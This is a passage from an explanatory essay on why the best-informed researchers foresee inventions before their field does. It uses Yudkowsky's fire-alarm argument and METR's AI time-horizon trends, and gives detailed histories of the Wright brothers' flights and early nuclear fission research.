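# Peak and average knowledge in technology, and the lag in outsiders' estimates of AI progress

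## Why the best-informed few see a technology coming before their field does

At any given time, a few people in a technical field, often a single team, understand its open problems far better than a typical researcher does. They may finish an invention while most of their colleagues still think it is decades away. This matters to anyone who asks experts how soon a technology will arrive, because most of them don't know what the leading team knows. The usual examples are the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, and much of the recent debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

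*Peak knowledge* is what the best-informed person or team in a field knows at a given time. The *average expert view* is what the typical qualified person in the field believes, roughly the median answer in a survey. An *outsider* is anyone without access to the leading project's current results, including experts in the same field. The *diffusion lag* is how long a given group takes to believe a result after it becomes known at the frontier. The lag varies by group, since specialists may accept a result within weeks and the public only after years.

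### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument connecting these terms comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across more or less all intellectual work. Yudkowsky was answering colleagues who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on its safety. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, groups of three students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted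 that no such signal would precede AGI.

The third of his five reasons is that "progress is driven by peak knowledge, not average knowledge". The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. An invention arrives when the people who know the most can build it, so its date depends on peak knowledge.
2. Most people, including most experts in the field, have something close to average knowledge and do not see the leading project's results.
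3. They judge how far off the invention is by how hard it looks to them, with the ideas and tools they have.
4. Their sense of distance therefore tells a listener little about the date.

Few people would dispute that inventors are better informed than their colleagues, or that most experts are not the inventors, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about how difficult a problem feels. Yudkowsky says that people who confidently predict "fifty years" simply don't see how to do the thing. That feels the same to a researcher whether the invention is fifty years away or two. To estimate the time left, the researcher would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people mostly learn that by solving the problem. Even future inventors can misjudge the time left. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Enrico Fermi in 1939, each within three years of his own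 success.

He also explains why the work keeps feeling difficult as a field advances. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate today could do in a week anything the whole research community could do then with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Tools improve that quickly, but researchers at serious laboratories always work on whatever is still hard with the newest tools, so their work feels as difficult as before. The essayist Gwern Branwen describes a related habit in *Technology Forecasting*. Pessimists picture one route to an invention, find a step that looks unlikely, and conclude that the invention will fail, although only one of many possible routes needs to work.

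### How far ahead the best-informed person stands

A simple model shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a field has 10,000 people, and their knowledge of a problem can be measured by a single number that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best-informed person would then be, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) If everyone learns at the same pace, so that the whole curve moves up by 0.25 standard deviations a year, the average person will reach the best-informed person's current level in 3.85 ÷ 0.25 = 15.4 years.

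| Rank in a field of 10,000 | Standard deviations above the mean | Years behind the best-informed person |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.85 | 0 |
| 2nd | 3.6 | 1 |
| 10th | 3.1 | 3 |
| 100th | 2.33 | 6 |
| 1,000th | 1.28 | 10 |
| Average | 0 | 15 |

Someone in the top one per cent of the field, whom a journalist would call a leading expert, is still six years behind. The size of the field makes little difference. The average person lags by 13 years in a field of 1,000 people and by 19 in a field of a million. The pace of learning matters much more, because doubling it halves every figure in the right-hand column. The pace of 0.25 is assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured it.

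In this model, unequal knowledge alone gives experts' estimates a steady bias, which isn't enough to show that their sense of distance tells us little. Suppose that in ten years the best-informed person will know enough to build the invention, and that in 25 years an average expert will too. Asked when they could build it themselves, the average expert would correctly answer 25 years today and 15 years on the day of the invention. As a forecast of the invention, this answer is always 15 years too late, but it falls each year, and a listener who knew the size of the error could subtract it. The argument therefore also has to assume that experts cannot feel the distance shrink, which is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

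Real fields differ from the model in ways that can lengthen or shorten the lag. Teams pool their members' knowledge, so the peak may be well above any individual's. Knowledge also has many dimensions. If an invention needs three unrelated skills, each at a level that one person in a hundred reaches, then only one person in a million has all three, and a field of 10,000 will probably contain nobody who does. But it will contain about a hundred people with each skill, so a team of three could have all the skills needed. An outsider who compares the problem with any single person's abilities, including their own, will miss this.

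Publication shortens the lag. Researchers don't have to spend 15 years rediscovering what a colleague has published, and a public demonstration can close much of the gap in a day. The 15-year figure applies to a field in which everyone learns separately, so it is a poor guide to the lag wherever results circulate freely.

### Stale estimates and forecast errors

A *stale estimate* is a belief about present capability that was once accurate but that its holder has not updated. A *forecast error* is a wrong belief about the future. People who argue about AI often confuse the two, although the remedies differ. Newer information corrects a stale estimate, but someone with perfect information about the present can still forecast badly.

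Specialists make both kinds of mistake. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an inquiry into how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. A week later Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could accelerate its own development, reported that he had learned from it that his picture of the present was out of date. He wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized".

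Ajeya Cotra misjudged how fast AI would improve. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the year-end value of METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. She knew the current figure, about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and gave 24 hours as her median for December. By early March METR had put a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. She added that the new measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, but on a new and harder set of tasks, so the size of her error is still unclear.

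The size of a stale estimate is easier to work out. If a measure doubles every *d* months, it goes through *L*/*d* doublings in *L* months, and a belief that is *L* months old understates it by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A year-old estimate of these time horizons is therefore 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings behind, which makes it too low by a factor of about ten. An estimate is too low by a factor of 3.2 after six months and 32 after eighteen.

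Delays from different causes add up, and the factors by which they lower a reader's estimate multiply. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may have no measurement for some time after a model comes out. If a measurement takes three months to appear and a reader hears of it six months later, the reader's information is already nine months old. The two delays lower the estimate by factors of 1.8 and 3.2, or 5.7 together.

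The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 and 130.8 days for the years since 2023, which would make a year-old belief too low by a factor of 3.6 or 7. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

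### Why a tenfold error in one measure is not a tenfold error in capability

A model with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as capable in any general sense, and equal multiples do not represent equal progress even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

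The tasks behind the doubling time also have answers that a computer can check, and AI has advanced fastest on such tasks because developers can train models on them automatically. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test designs had improved over the year, though, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who still held last year's view of that skill would be out of date by about a grade, which can't sensibly be converted into a factor of ten.

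Data on everyday work inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI with the horizons expected from METR's trend. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the expected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Naam estimated the expected horizons indirectly, by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply, which matters more for the formula. Slower growth means a larger *d*, so a year-old belief about messy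 office work may be much less than tenfold too low.

### Testing the premises

Yudkowsky offers an anecdote and a survey as evidence that experts judge how far off a technology is by how difficult it seems to them. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. One was a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas, on which the panellist expected scores to stay below 80%. Within months a new result raised the best score from between 50 and 60% to about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin. Yudkowsky's point was that the panel had fallen silent, when people with a working model of progress over decades should have had some two-year predictions ready.

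The survey is stronger evidence because it does not depend on one man's memory of a meeting. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues reported the forecasts of 352 machine learning researchers. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A randomly chosen group answered the same question about every *task* and gave even odds within 44 years. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the 77-year gap is hard to explain if the respondents were relying on any settled view of how the field would develop. It is plausible that they were relying on their sense of difficulty, though the gap does not prove it.

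The game of Go is an example from AI itself. Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the strongest player in the world, the consensus in the field was that beating a human champion was at least five to ten years away, as the economist David Friedman recalled in Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including About AI* (2018).

One objection to all such examples is that writers choose them for their surprising endings. Writers remember the Wrights and Fermi, but nobody collects the cases in which experts called a technology distant and it stayed distant. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, made this case against Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, who had relied on much the same handful of stories. He thought each story was less clear-cut than they had suggested, but his objection holds even if every story is accurate. Suppose experts make 1,000 confident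 statements that some technology is impossible or far away. If experts are right 99% of the time, ten of the statements fail, and if they are right 1% of the time, 990 fail. A writer looking for striking failures can find four in either case, so four such stories barely help us tell how often experts are right.

In a random sample, by contrast, four failures in four draws would have a probability of one in 100 million if experts were right 99% of the time, and 96% if they were right 1% of the time. A fair test therefore needs a list of forecasts chosen before their outcomes were known. Muehlhauser (2016) began this kind of work in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, which checked predictions from one famous book of long-range forecasts. Aird himself largely agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusions. A few true stories show that eminent scientists can be wrong when they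 call something impossible, but they cannot show how often this happens.

The argument also gives no reason to think that a particular invention is close. Suppose that experts say "fifty years" every year for the sixty years before a technology arrives. Only two of those sixty statements fall within the last two years, so a listener who takes "fifty years" to mean that the technology is almost finished will be wrong far more often than right. Ignorance of the frontier justifies a wider range of dates, with more weight on the early ones than the average expert gives them and still plenty on the late ones.

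Yudkowsky concedes that people who said powered flight was decades away were right when it was decades away, and he writes of AI, "I don't mean to say we know that AGI is imminent". He claimed that nobody knew how many more insights AGI would need, and that the next breakthrough would not reveal the number either. The same reasoning counts against confident predictions of early arrival, which people have long made about AI. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay (2017), a user named zabuni objected that AI had the opposite problem from the aeroplane, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than zabuni had been alive. Leading researchers have made that mistake too, including Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 expected AI to overtake radiologists within years.

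Grace, who led the 2017 survey, replied to Yudkowsky at length in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed "forcefully" with about half of his essay and did not contest the point about peak knowledge, but she rejected the picture of people who stay equally uncertain until the very end. In her account, evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early despite some embarrassment, others look into the matter, and concern rises gradually. Worry about the ozone layer grew this way in the 1970s, from a few scientists to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and then to national bans on the chemicals responsible, without any single event that made the worry respectable. She doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposed, since people often ignore them. She wrote that someone whose best guess had been to do nothing about AGI should not leap into action just because no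 alarm will sound, but should read the signals that exist and allow for the social pressure to seem relaxed.

A LessWrong commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that the general lack of alarms makes matters worse, because nothing then creates the shared knowledge people need to act together. That is a fair point about collective action. But for an individual trying to estimate a date, Grace is still right that an outsider usually has some evidence about the frontier, and looking for it shortens the lag.

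How much outsiders can learn depends on what the leading project discloses. In 2020 Aird doubted that the secret wartime work on nuclear weapons was a good guide to AI, because civilian laboratories led AI research and, if anything, published too freely. By late 2026 this contrast in secrecy was weaker. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its study of AI-accelerated research, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

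## Powered flight, 1901 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, also chose carefully what to disclose, and their letters show almost month by month who knew what. Some specialists accepted their first short flight, in December 1903, within weeks, although in the popular version of the story the world refused to believe it for nearly five years. Those specialists missed how far the machine improved over the next two years.

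### From a pessimistic forecast to a 24-mile flight

In August 1901 the Wright brothers left their camp near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, after their glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. According to *Aviation Quotations*, a collection of remarks about flight, Wilbur told the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908 that he had said to Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which Wilbur said he had predicted flight, but not "within our lifetime", and adds that Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. All three are later recollections, so the number is uncertain, but they agree that in 1901, 28 months before he achieved flight, Wilbur thought it was very far off. He made this forecast error while at the frontier of the field. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer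 who corresponded with many of the people working on flight, had just assured the brothers that nobody had got better results from a glider.

The Wright brothers almost gave up, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Then Chanute invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers, and preparing the talk made him review everything they had learned. In September he told the engineers that builders already knew how to make adequate wings and engines. He said the remaining obstacle was "inability to balance and steer" and that all other difficulties were "of minor importance", as quoted in the online history *The Wright Brothers*.

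The brothers still had to find out why their wings lifted so little. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* its speed through the air, *C* a number that depends on its shape and angle, and *k* a constant for air pressure. The usual value of *k* was 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights' glider measurements pointed to about 0.0033, so the old value promised half as much lift again as a wing would really give. To find *C*, they built a small wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 and measured dozens of model wings. Long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones of the same area. By the end of the year they could calculate how a wing would perform before building it, with better data than anyone else had.

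On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk, the longest covering 852 feet (260 metres) in 59 seconds. In 1904 they moved to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. They made 105 flights there that year, flew their first full circle on 20 September, and twice stayed up for five minutes, covering about three miles. The largest gains came within a fortnight the next autumn. Wilbur Wright (1905) listed them in a letter to Chanute on 19 October: flights of 18 kilometres on 26 September, 24.5 on 3 October, 33.5 on 4 October and 39 (24 miles) on 5 October, when the fuel ran out after 38 minutes. The distance of their longest flight had grown 150-fold in less than 22 months, doubling about every three months.

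### What experts and journalists wrote

In the same month as Wilbur's talk to the engineers, the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known scientists in America, argued in the *McClure's* magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* that the obstacle to flight was weight. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine would make it eight times as heavy but give it only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine for even one person would need some new metal or new force.

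Newcomb left out speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine could support its weight by flying 41% faster (√2 times as fast). His account of what machines could already do was also five years out of date when he published it, because Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model for about half a mile in 1896.

In October 1903 Newcomb asked in the *Independent* how a pilot could ever land. "Once he stops he falls a dead mass", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). By then the Wrights had made hundreds of glides, landing each time without an engine, and *Scientific American* had described their gliding in 1902. But Newcomb was less absolute than his reputation suggests. In the same article, quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would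 see natural forces that let people fly between continents.

Langley's full-sized machine, for which the US Army had paid $50,000, failed on 7 October 1903. Two days later a *New York Times* editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco", as quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*. The editorial compared invention with the evolution of birds and supposed that a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years". EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out that a working machine flew 69 days after the editorial. The comparison was mostly a joke at Langley's expense, so it is poor evidence of what engineers expected. Wilbur Wright responded to Langley's failure in a letter to Chanute of October 1903, writing, "It seems to be our turn to throw now".

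*Scientific American* gives a better record of informed opinion because its editors wrote about the Wrights so often. They published an article on the first flight nine days after it happened (Wright Brothers History, 2025), and in June 1904 they mentioned the "successful flight at Kitty Hawk" as fact. But in December 1905 they gave the Wrights' best result as a flight of "over half a mile", according to the brothers' authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*. The Wrights had by then flown 24 miles, so the editors' outdated figure was too low by a factor of almost fifty.

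Scientific American didn't believe the true figures for the Wrights' flights when a Paris paper printed them. Its article *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*, published on 13 January 1906 (some modern copies misdate it to 1905), gave two main reasons for doubt. Langley had never managed to launch a machine with a man aboard, and an American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", would surely have found the story.

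In spring 1906, Scientific American sent questions to seventeen witnesses whom the Wrights had named. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published on 7 April, reported that eleven had replied. Even then, the magazine's reversal was uneven. On 24 November it wrote that "no really practical machine of the kind has as yet been produced". Three weeks later, according to excerpts it republished, it wrote that the witnesses' letters had "completely set at rest all doubt".

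### Armies and rival inventors

Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers*, available online from Dayton History Books, prints the brothers' correspondence with the US Army. On 18 January 1905 they told their congressman about their 1904 flights and offered to supply machines for scouting. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it did not fund experiments, though the brothers had not asked it to, and that their machine had evidently not reached "the stage of practical operation". The brothers wrote again on 9 October, four days after the 24-mile flight, and received almost the same paragraph in reply. On 24 October the Board resolved to do nothing more until a machine had demonstrated horizontal flight with an operator aboard.

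The Board had reason to be wary because it heard from many cranks and Langley had just failed with Army money. But under the October offer, the Army would not have had to accept a machine until it had flown at least 25 miles in a trial. If the claim was false, the Army would have lost little more than some officers' time and perhaps faced some ridicule, so refusing made sense only if the claim was almost certainly false. The Board had no good grounds for such certainty and did not look for any. In May 1906, after a senator intervened, its president said he would consider a proposal, but the brothers refused to make the first move again. They submitted a bid in January 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, three years after their first letter.

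The British War Office showed interest much sooner. It sent Lieutenant Colonel J. E. Capper to Dayton in October 1904, and he asked the Wrights for a proposal. British officials insisted on seeing a flight before they signed anything, but the brothers would not fly for them without an agreement. In December 1906 the British declined to buy. The Wrights suspected that the British only wanted to keep track of an invention that would make their island less isolated. If so, their refusal to buy is weak evidence of what they believed about the airplane.

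French aeronauts had more to lose by believing the Wrights, because several of them hoped to fly first. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club de France, told the brothers in March 1905 that he did not believe the reports and would pay his own way to America to see a flight, according to the notes to a Wright letter of April 1905. In November the brothers sent detailed accounts to a French publisher, two British contacts and Carl Dienstbach, who wrote for a German aeronautical journal, according to a Wright letter of December 1905. L'Aérophile's *L'Aéroplane Wright* (1906) included another letter from them and two from an American who had investigated their claims in Dayton. Most members of the Aéro-Club remained sceptical.

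Outsiders judged the state of the art by the flights they could watch. On 12 November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian, flew 220 metres before a large crowd in Paris. In *Wright Brothers' Motor Flyer*, Chanute considered Santos-Dumont hardly as far advanced as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. When Wilbur Wright finally flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908, Archdeacon, who was watching, was sure he would fail, according to Dayton History Books. The French pilot Léon Delagrange conceded, "Nous sommes battus" ("We are beaten"), as Van Hare (2016) relates in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*.

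### How long each group took

Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies in Ohio, was at Huffman Prairie for the Wright brothers' first full circle in September 1904. His readers waited more than three months for the news because the brothers had sworn him to secrecy until 1 January 1905, when he published *My Flying-Machine Story* in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture* (Root, 1905). Chanute learned of the 24-mile flight from Wilbur's letter of 19 October 1905 and believed it at once, though he had not seen the long flights himself. In his reply three days later, he called it "a perfect marvel" that the newspapers had missed the story (Chanute, 1905).

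The public remained largely unconvinced until 1908. That May, reporters hid in the woods near Kitty Hawk and watched the Wrights fly again. According to Kelly, a Cleveland editor told the sender of an early report to "cut out the wild-cat stuff". Many newspapers ignored the later reports. In June a writer in The New York Times said that flight, long "a fascinating absurdity", now looked practical. Kelly dates the end of widespread disbelief to Orville's trials at Fort Myer, near Washington, that September. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly* puts full understanding later, after Wilbur flew over Manhattan in 1909. No opinion surveys exist, so these dates are historians' judgments.

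The table counts the diffusion lag from the flight of 5 October 1905, when the Wrights clearly had a practical machine.

| Group | What persuaded them | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at Huffman Prairie | Watching | 5 October 1905 | None |
| Octave Chanute | Wilbur's letter | 22 October 1905 | 17 days |
| *Scientific American* | Replies from witnesses | April to December 1906 | 6 to 14 months |
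| US Army | Published reports, news from Europe | May 1906 to January 1908 | 8 to 28 months |
| Most French aeronauts | The flights near Le Mans | August 1908 | 34 months |
| American public | Press reports, then Fort Myer | May to September 1908 | 31 to 35 months |

For the public, the lag from the first flight in 1903 was about four years and nine months.

### Why disbelief lasted

Kelly argued that the Wrights' secrecy was a myth that journalists adopted to excuse themselves. He has a point about the early months. Orville's telegram home on 17 December 1903, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces, included "inform press". In May 1904 the brothers invited reporters to Huffman Prairie, and about a dozen came. The engine misfired, and the machine flew only about sixty feet.

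The Wrights' own letters contradict Kelly's account of what followed, and they are better evidence because he relied heavily on interviews given decades later. By October 1904 the brothers had decided to keep the experiments "strictly secret for the present", according to a Wright letter to Chanute. In June 1905 Wilbur Wright (1905) called foreigners' doubts "rather an advantage to us". The brothers stopped flying after a Dayton paper reported on 5 October that they were making sensational flights every day.

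The patent explains only part of this secrecy. The brothers stopped flying in October 1905, received the patent in 1906, and did not fly again until May 1908. They were holding out for a contract, and Chanute wrote that prospective buyers had also asked for secrecy.

Langley's failure made the Wrights' success look less likely, as *Scientific American* openly argued. Langley had an eminent position and $50,000, while Orville put the brothers' cash costs up to the first flight at less than $1,000. But money and reputation were poor measures of knowledge here. The Wrights' advantage came from their wing data and years of practice controlling aircraft, and few outsiders had seen either.

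Earlier claims of flight gave people a better reason to doubt the Wrights. In November 1906 *Scientific American* listed Hiram Maxim, Clément Ader, Augustus Herring and Gustave Whitehead alongside the Wrights as people who had "flown for short distances", but none of those four had made a controlled, sustained flight. Suppose a careful reader gave any new claim a 1 in 20 chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If consistent testimony from many neighbours is 100 times more likely when the flights happened than when they didn't, it raises the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an inquiry could make reasonable disbelief unreasonable.

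Many people never reached that second stage because they took others' silence as evidence against the flights. *Scientific American* doubted the flights partly because newspapers had not reported them. Meanwhile, people who had seen the flights from the electric railway kept asking the Dayton *Daily News* why it printed nothing. The paper's former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

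### What an outsider could have learned by checking

In 1904, people could have read about the first flight in *Scientific American* or in Chanute's survey for Popular Science Monthly (1904). In 1905, Sidney Hollands of Sheffield, England, learned more just by writing to the Wright brothers, who sent him an account of the previous year's work. The published letters of Wright, Wright and Langley include this account. The brothers later refused to send him photographs.

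The best check of the Wrights' claims took less than a week. Frank Lahm, an American member of the Aéro-Club, asked his relatives in Ohio to investigate, and the request reached his brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, in Chicago on 1 December 1905. Early French Flight (2017) recounts that Weaver had trouble finding anyone in Dayton who knew the Wrights until a telegraph boy gave him their address. Orville then took him to meet the farmers beside the field and the head of a local savings company, whose family had seen the flights. Weaver was fully convinced and sent Lahm a detailed report on 6 December. The check is weaker because Orville chose the witnesses, but a hoax would have required several respectable households along a public road to cooperate.

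Weaver saw the machine but not a flight, and he could not have learned how long rivals would need to match it. An earlier visit might have misled him, because in August 1901 Wilbur would have told him that nobody then alive would see people fly. A month later Wilbur could name the main problem that remained, which was far more useful to an outsider than his prediction.

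## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

In 1940 American physicists began keeping their research on splitting uranium secret. From then until the bombing of Hiroshima five years later, a physicist outside the secret projects could learn almost nothing new about the subject. The Wright brothers had hidden only one machine, and anyone who went to Dayton could still find neighbours who had watched it fly.

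In *fission*, a heavy atomic nucleus such as uranium's absorbs a neutron (one of the two kinds of particle in a nucleus) and splits into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and usually a few loose neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a *chain reaction*. Whether it keeps going depends on

*k* = *ν* × *p*,

where *ν* is the average number of neutrons that each fission releases and *p* is the share of them that cause another fission. The rest escape or end up in nuclei that don't split. Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies out. A reactor running steadily has a *k* of 1, and a bomb needs more. If *k* is 2, one fission leads to about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty, and some 80 steps would be enough for every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so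 there is a smallest amount, the *critical mass*, that can sustain the reaction.

### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's idea

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for power was talking moonshine. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, which were a hopelessly inefficient source of energy. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he also limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal", and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, among others, agreed with him. His claim was correct for 1933. But an early biography also quotes him as believing that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, and that forecast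 was wrong.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element might do this. In spring 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the idea of a critical mass and mentioned uranium and thorium among the unstable elements that might be suitable. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

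For the next five years, Szilard's colleagues had good reason to be sceptical. Leading British physicists thought his proposed reactions would not work, and the historian Spencer Weart confirms in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about those he was then considering. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements in turn but could not raise the £2,000 he needed.

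Szilard eventually gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in early January and saw at once what it might mean. On 26 January he sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

### What Fermi meant by ten per cent

Enrico Fermi, who had just moved from Italy to Columbia University in New York, had the same thought about uranium. The popular account of what followed, which Yudkowsky used in his 2017 essay, goes further than the record supports. In that account, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first reactor.

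Szilard wanted physicists to keep the subject secret, and around the end of January 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia professor, to put this to Fermi. By Szilard's account, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, which would make a chain reaction possible. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

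Fermi put the chance that fission would release the neutrons for a chain reaction at 10%. Later writers subtracted this from 100% to get the figure of 90%. His doubt was about a property of uranium that nobody had measured, and he did not say that a chain reaction was impossible or how many years it would take. The first reactor was nearly four years away, not three.

The whole exchange, including Rabi's part, appears to come from Szilard's memory. He described it on tape around 1960, two decades later and after Fermi's death. Popular versions such as If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* repeat his account. Documents from the time show that Fermi took the idea seriously. Weart found a news release of 24 February 1939 that quoted Fermi as saying a chain reaction was certainly a possibility, and by then he was working on experiments to look for the neutrons.

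Szilard had a physical reason to expect fission to release neutrons. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two halves of a uranium nucleus have too many. For example, when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits into barium and krypton, there are 144 neutrons in total, including any released, but the heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton have only 132 between them. A nucleus can also reduce a surplus by turning neutrons into protons, however, and nobody knew how many neutrons would be released instead. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller remembered discussing this uncertainty with Szilard at the end of January.

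Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium's rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. If these slow neutrons hit uranium and fast ones came out, the fast ones had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia. Fermi borrowed the neutron source and detected them too, using a different experiment.

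His estimate of 10% had lasted about five weeks. One such estimate is weak evidence about his judgment, because about one in ten of the things a good forecaster rates at 10% should turn out to be true.

### Disagreement among the best-informed

Physicists next needed to know how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia group estimated about two, which meant that half the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris estimated between three and four, and at 3.5 only 29% would have to. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40%. The two best-informed groups in the world therefore had quite different ideas of how hard a chain reaction would be.

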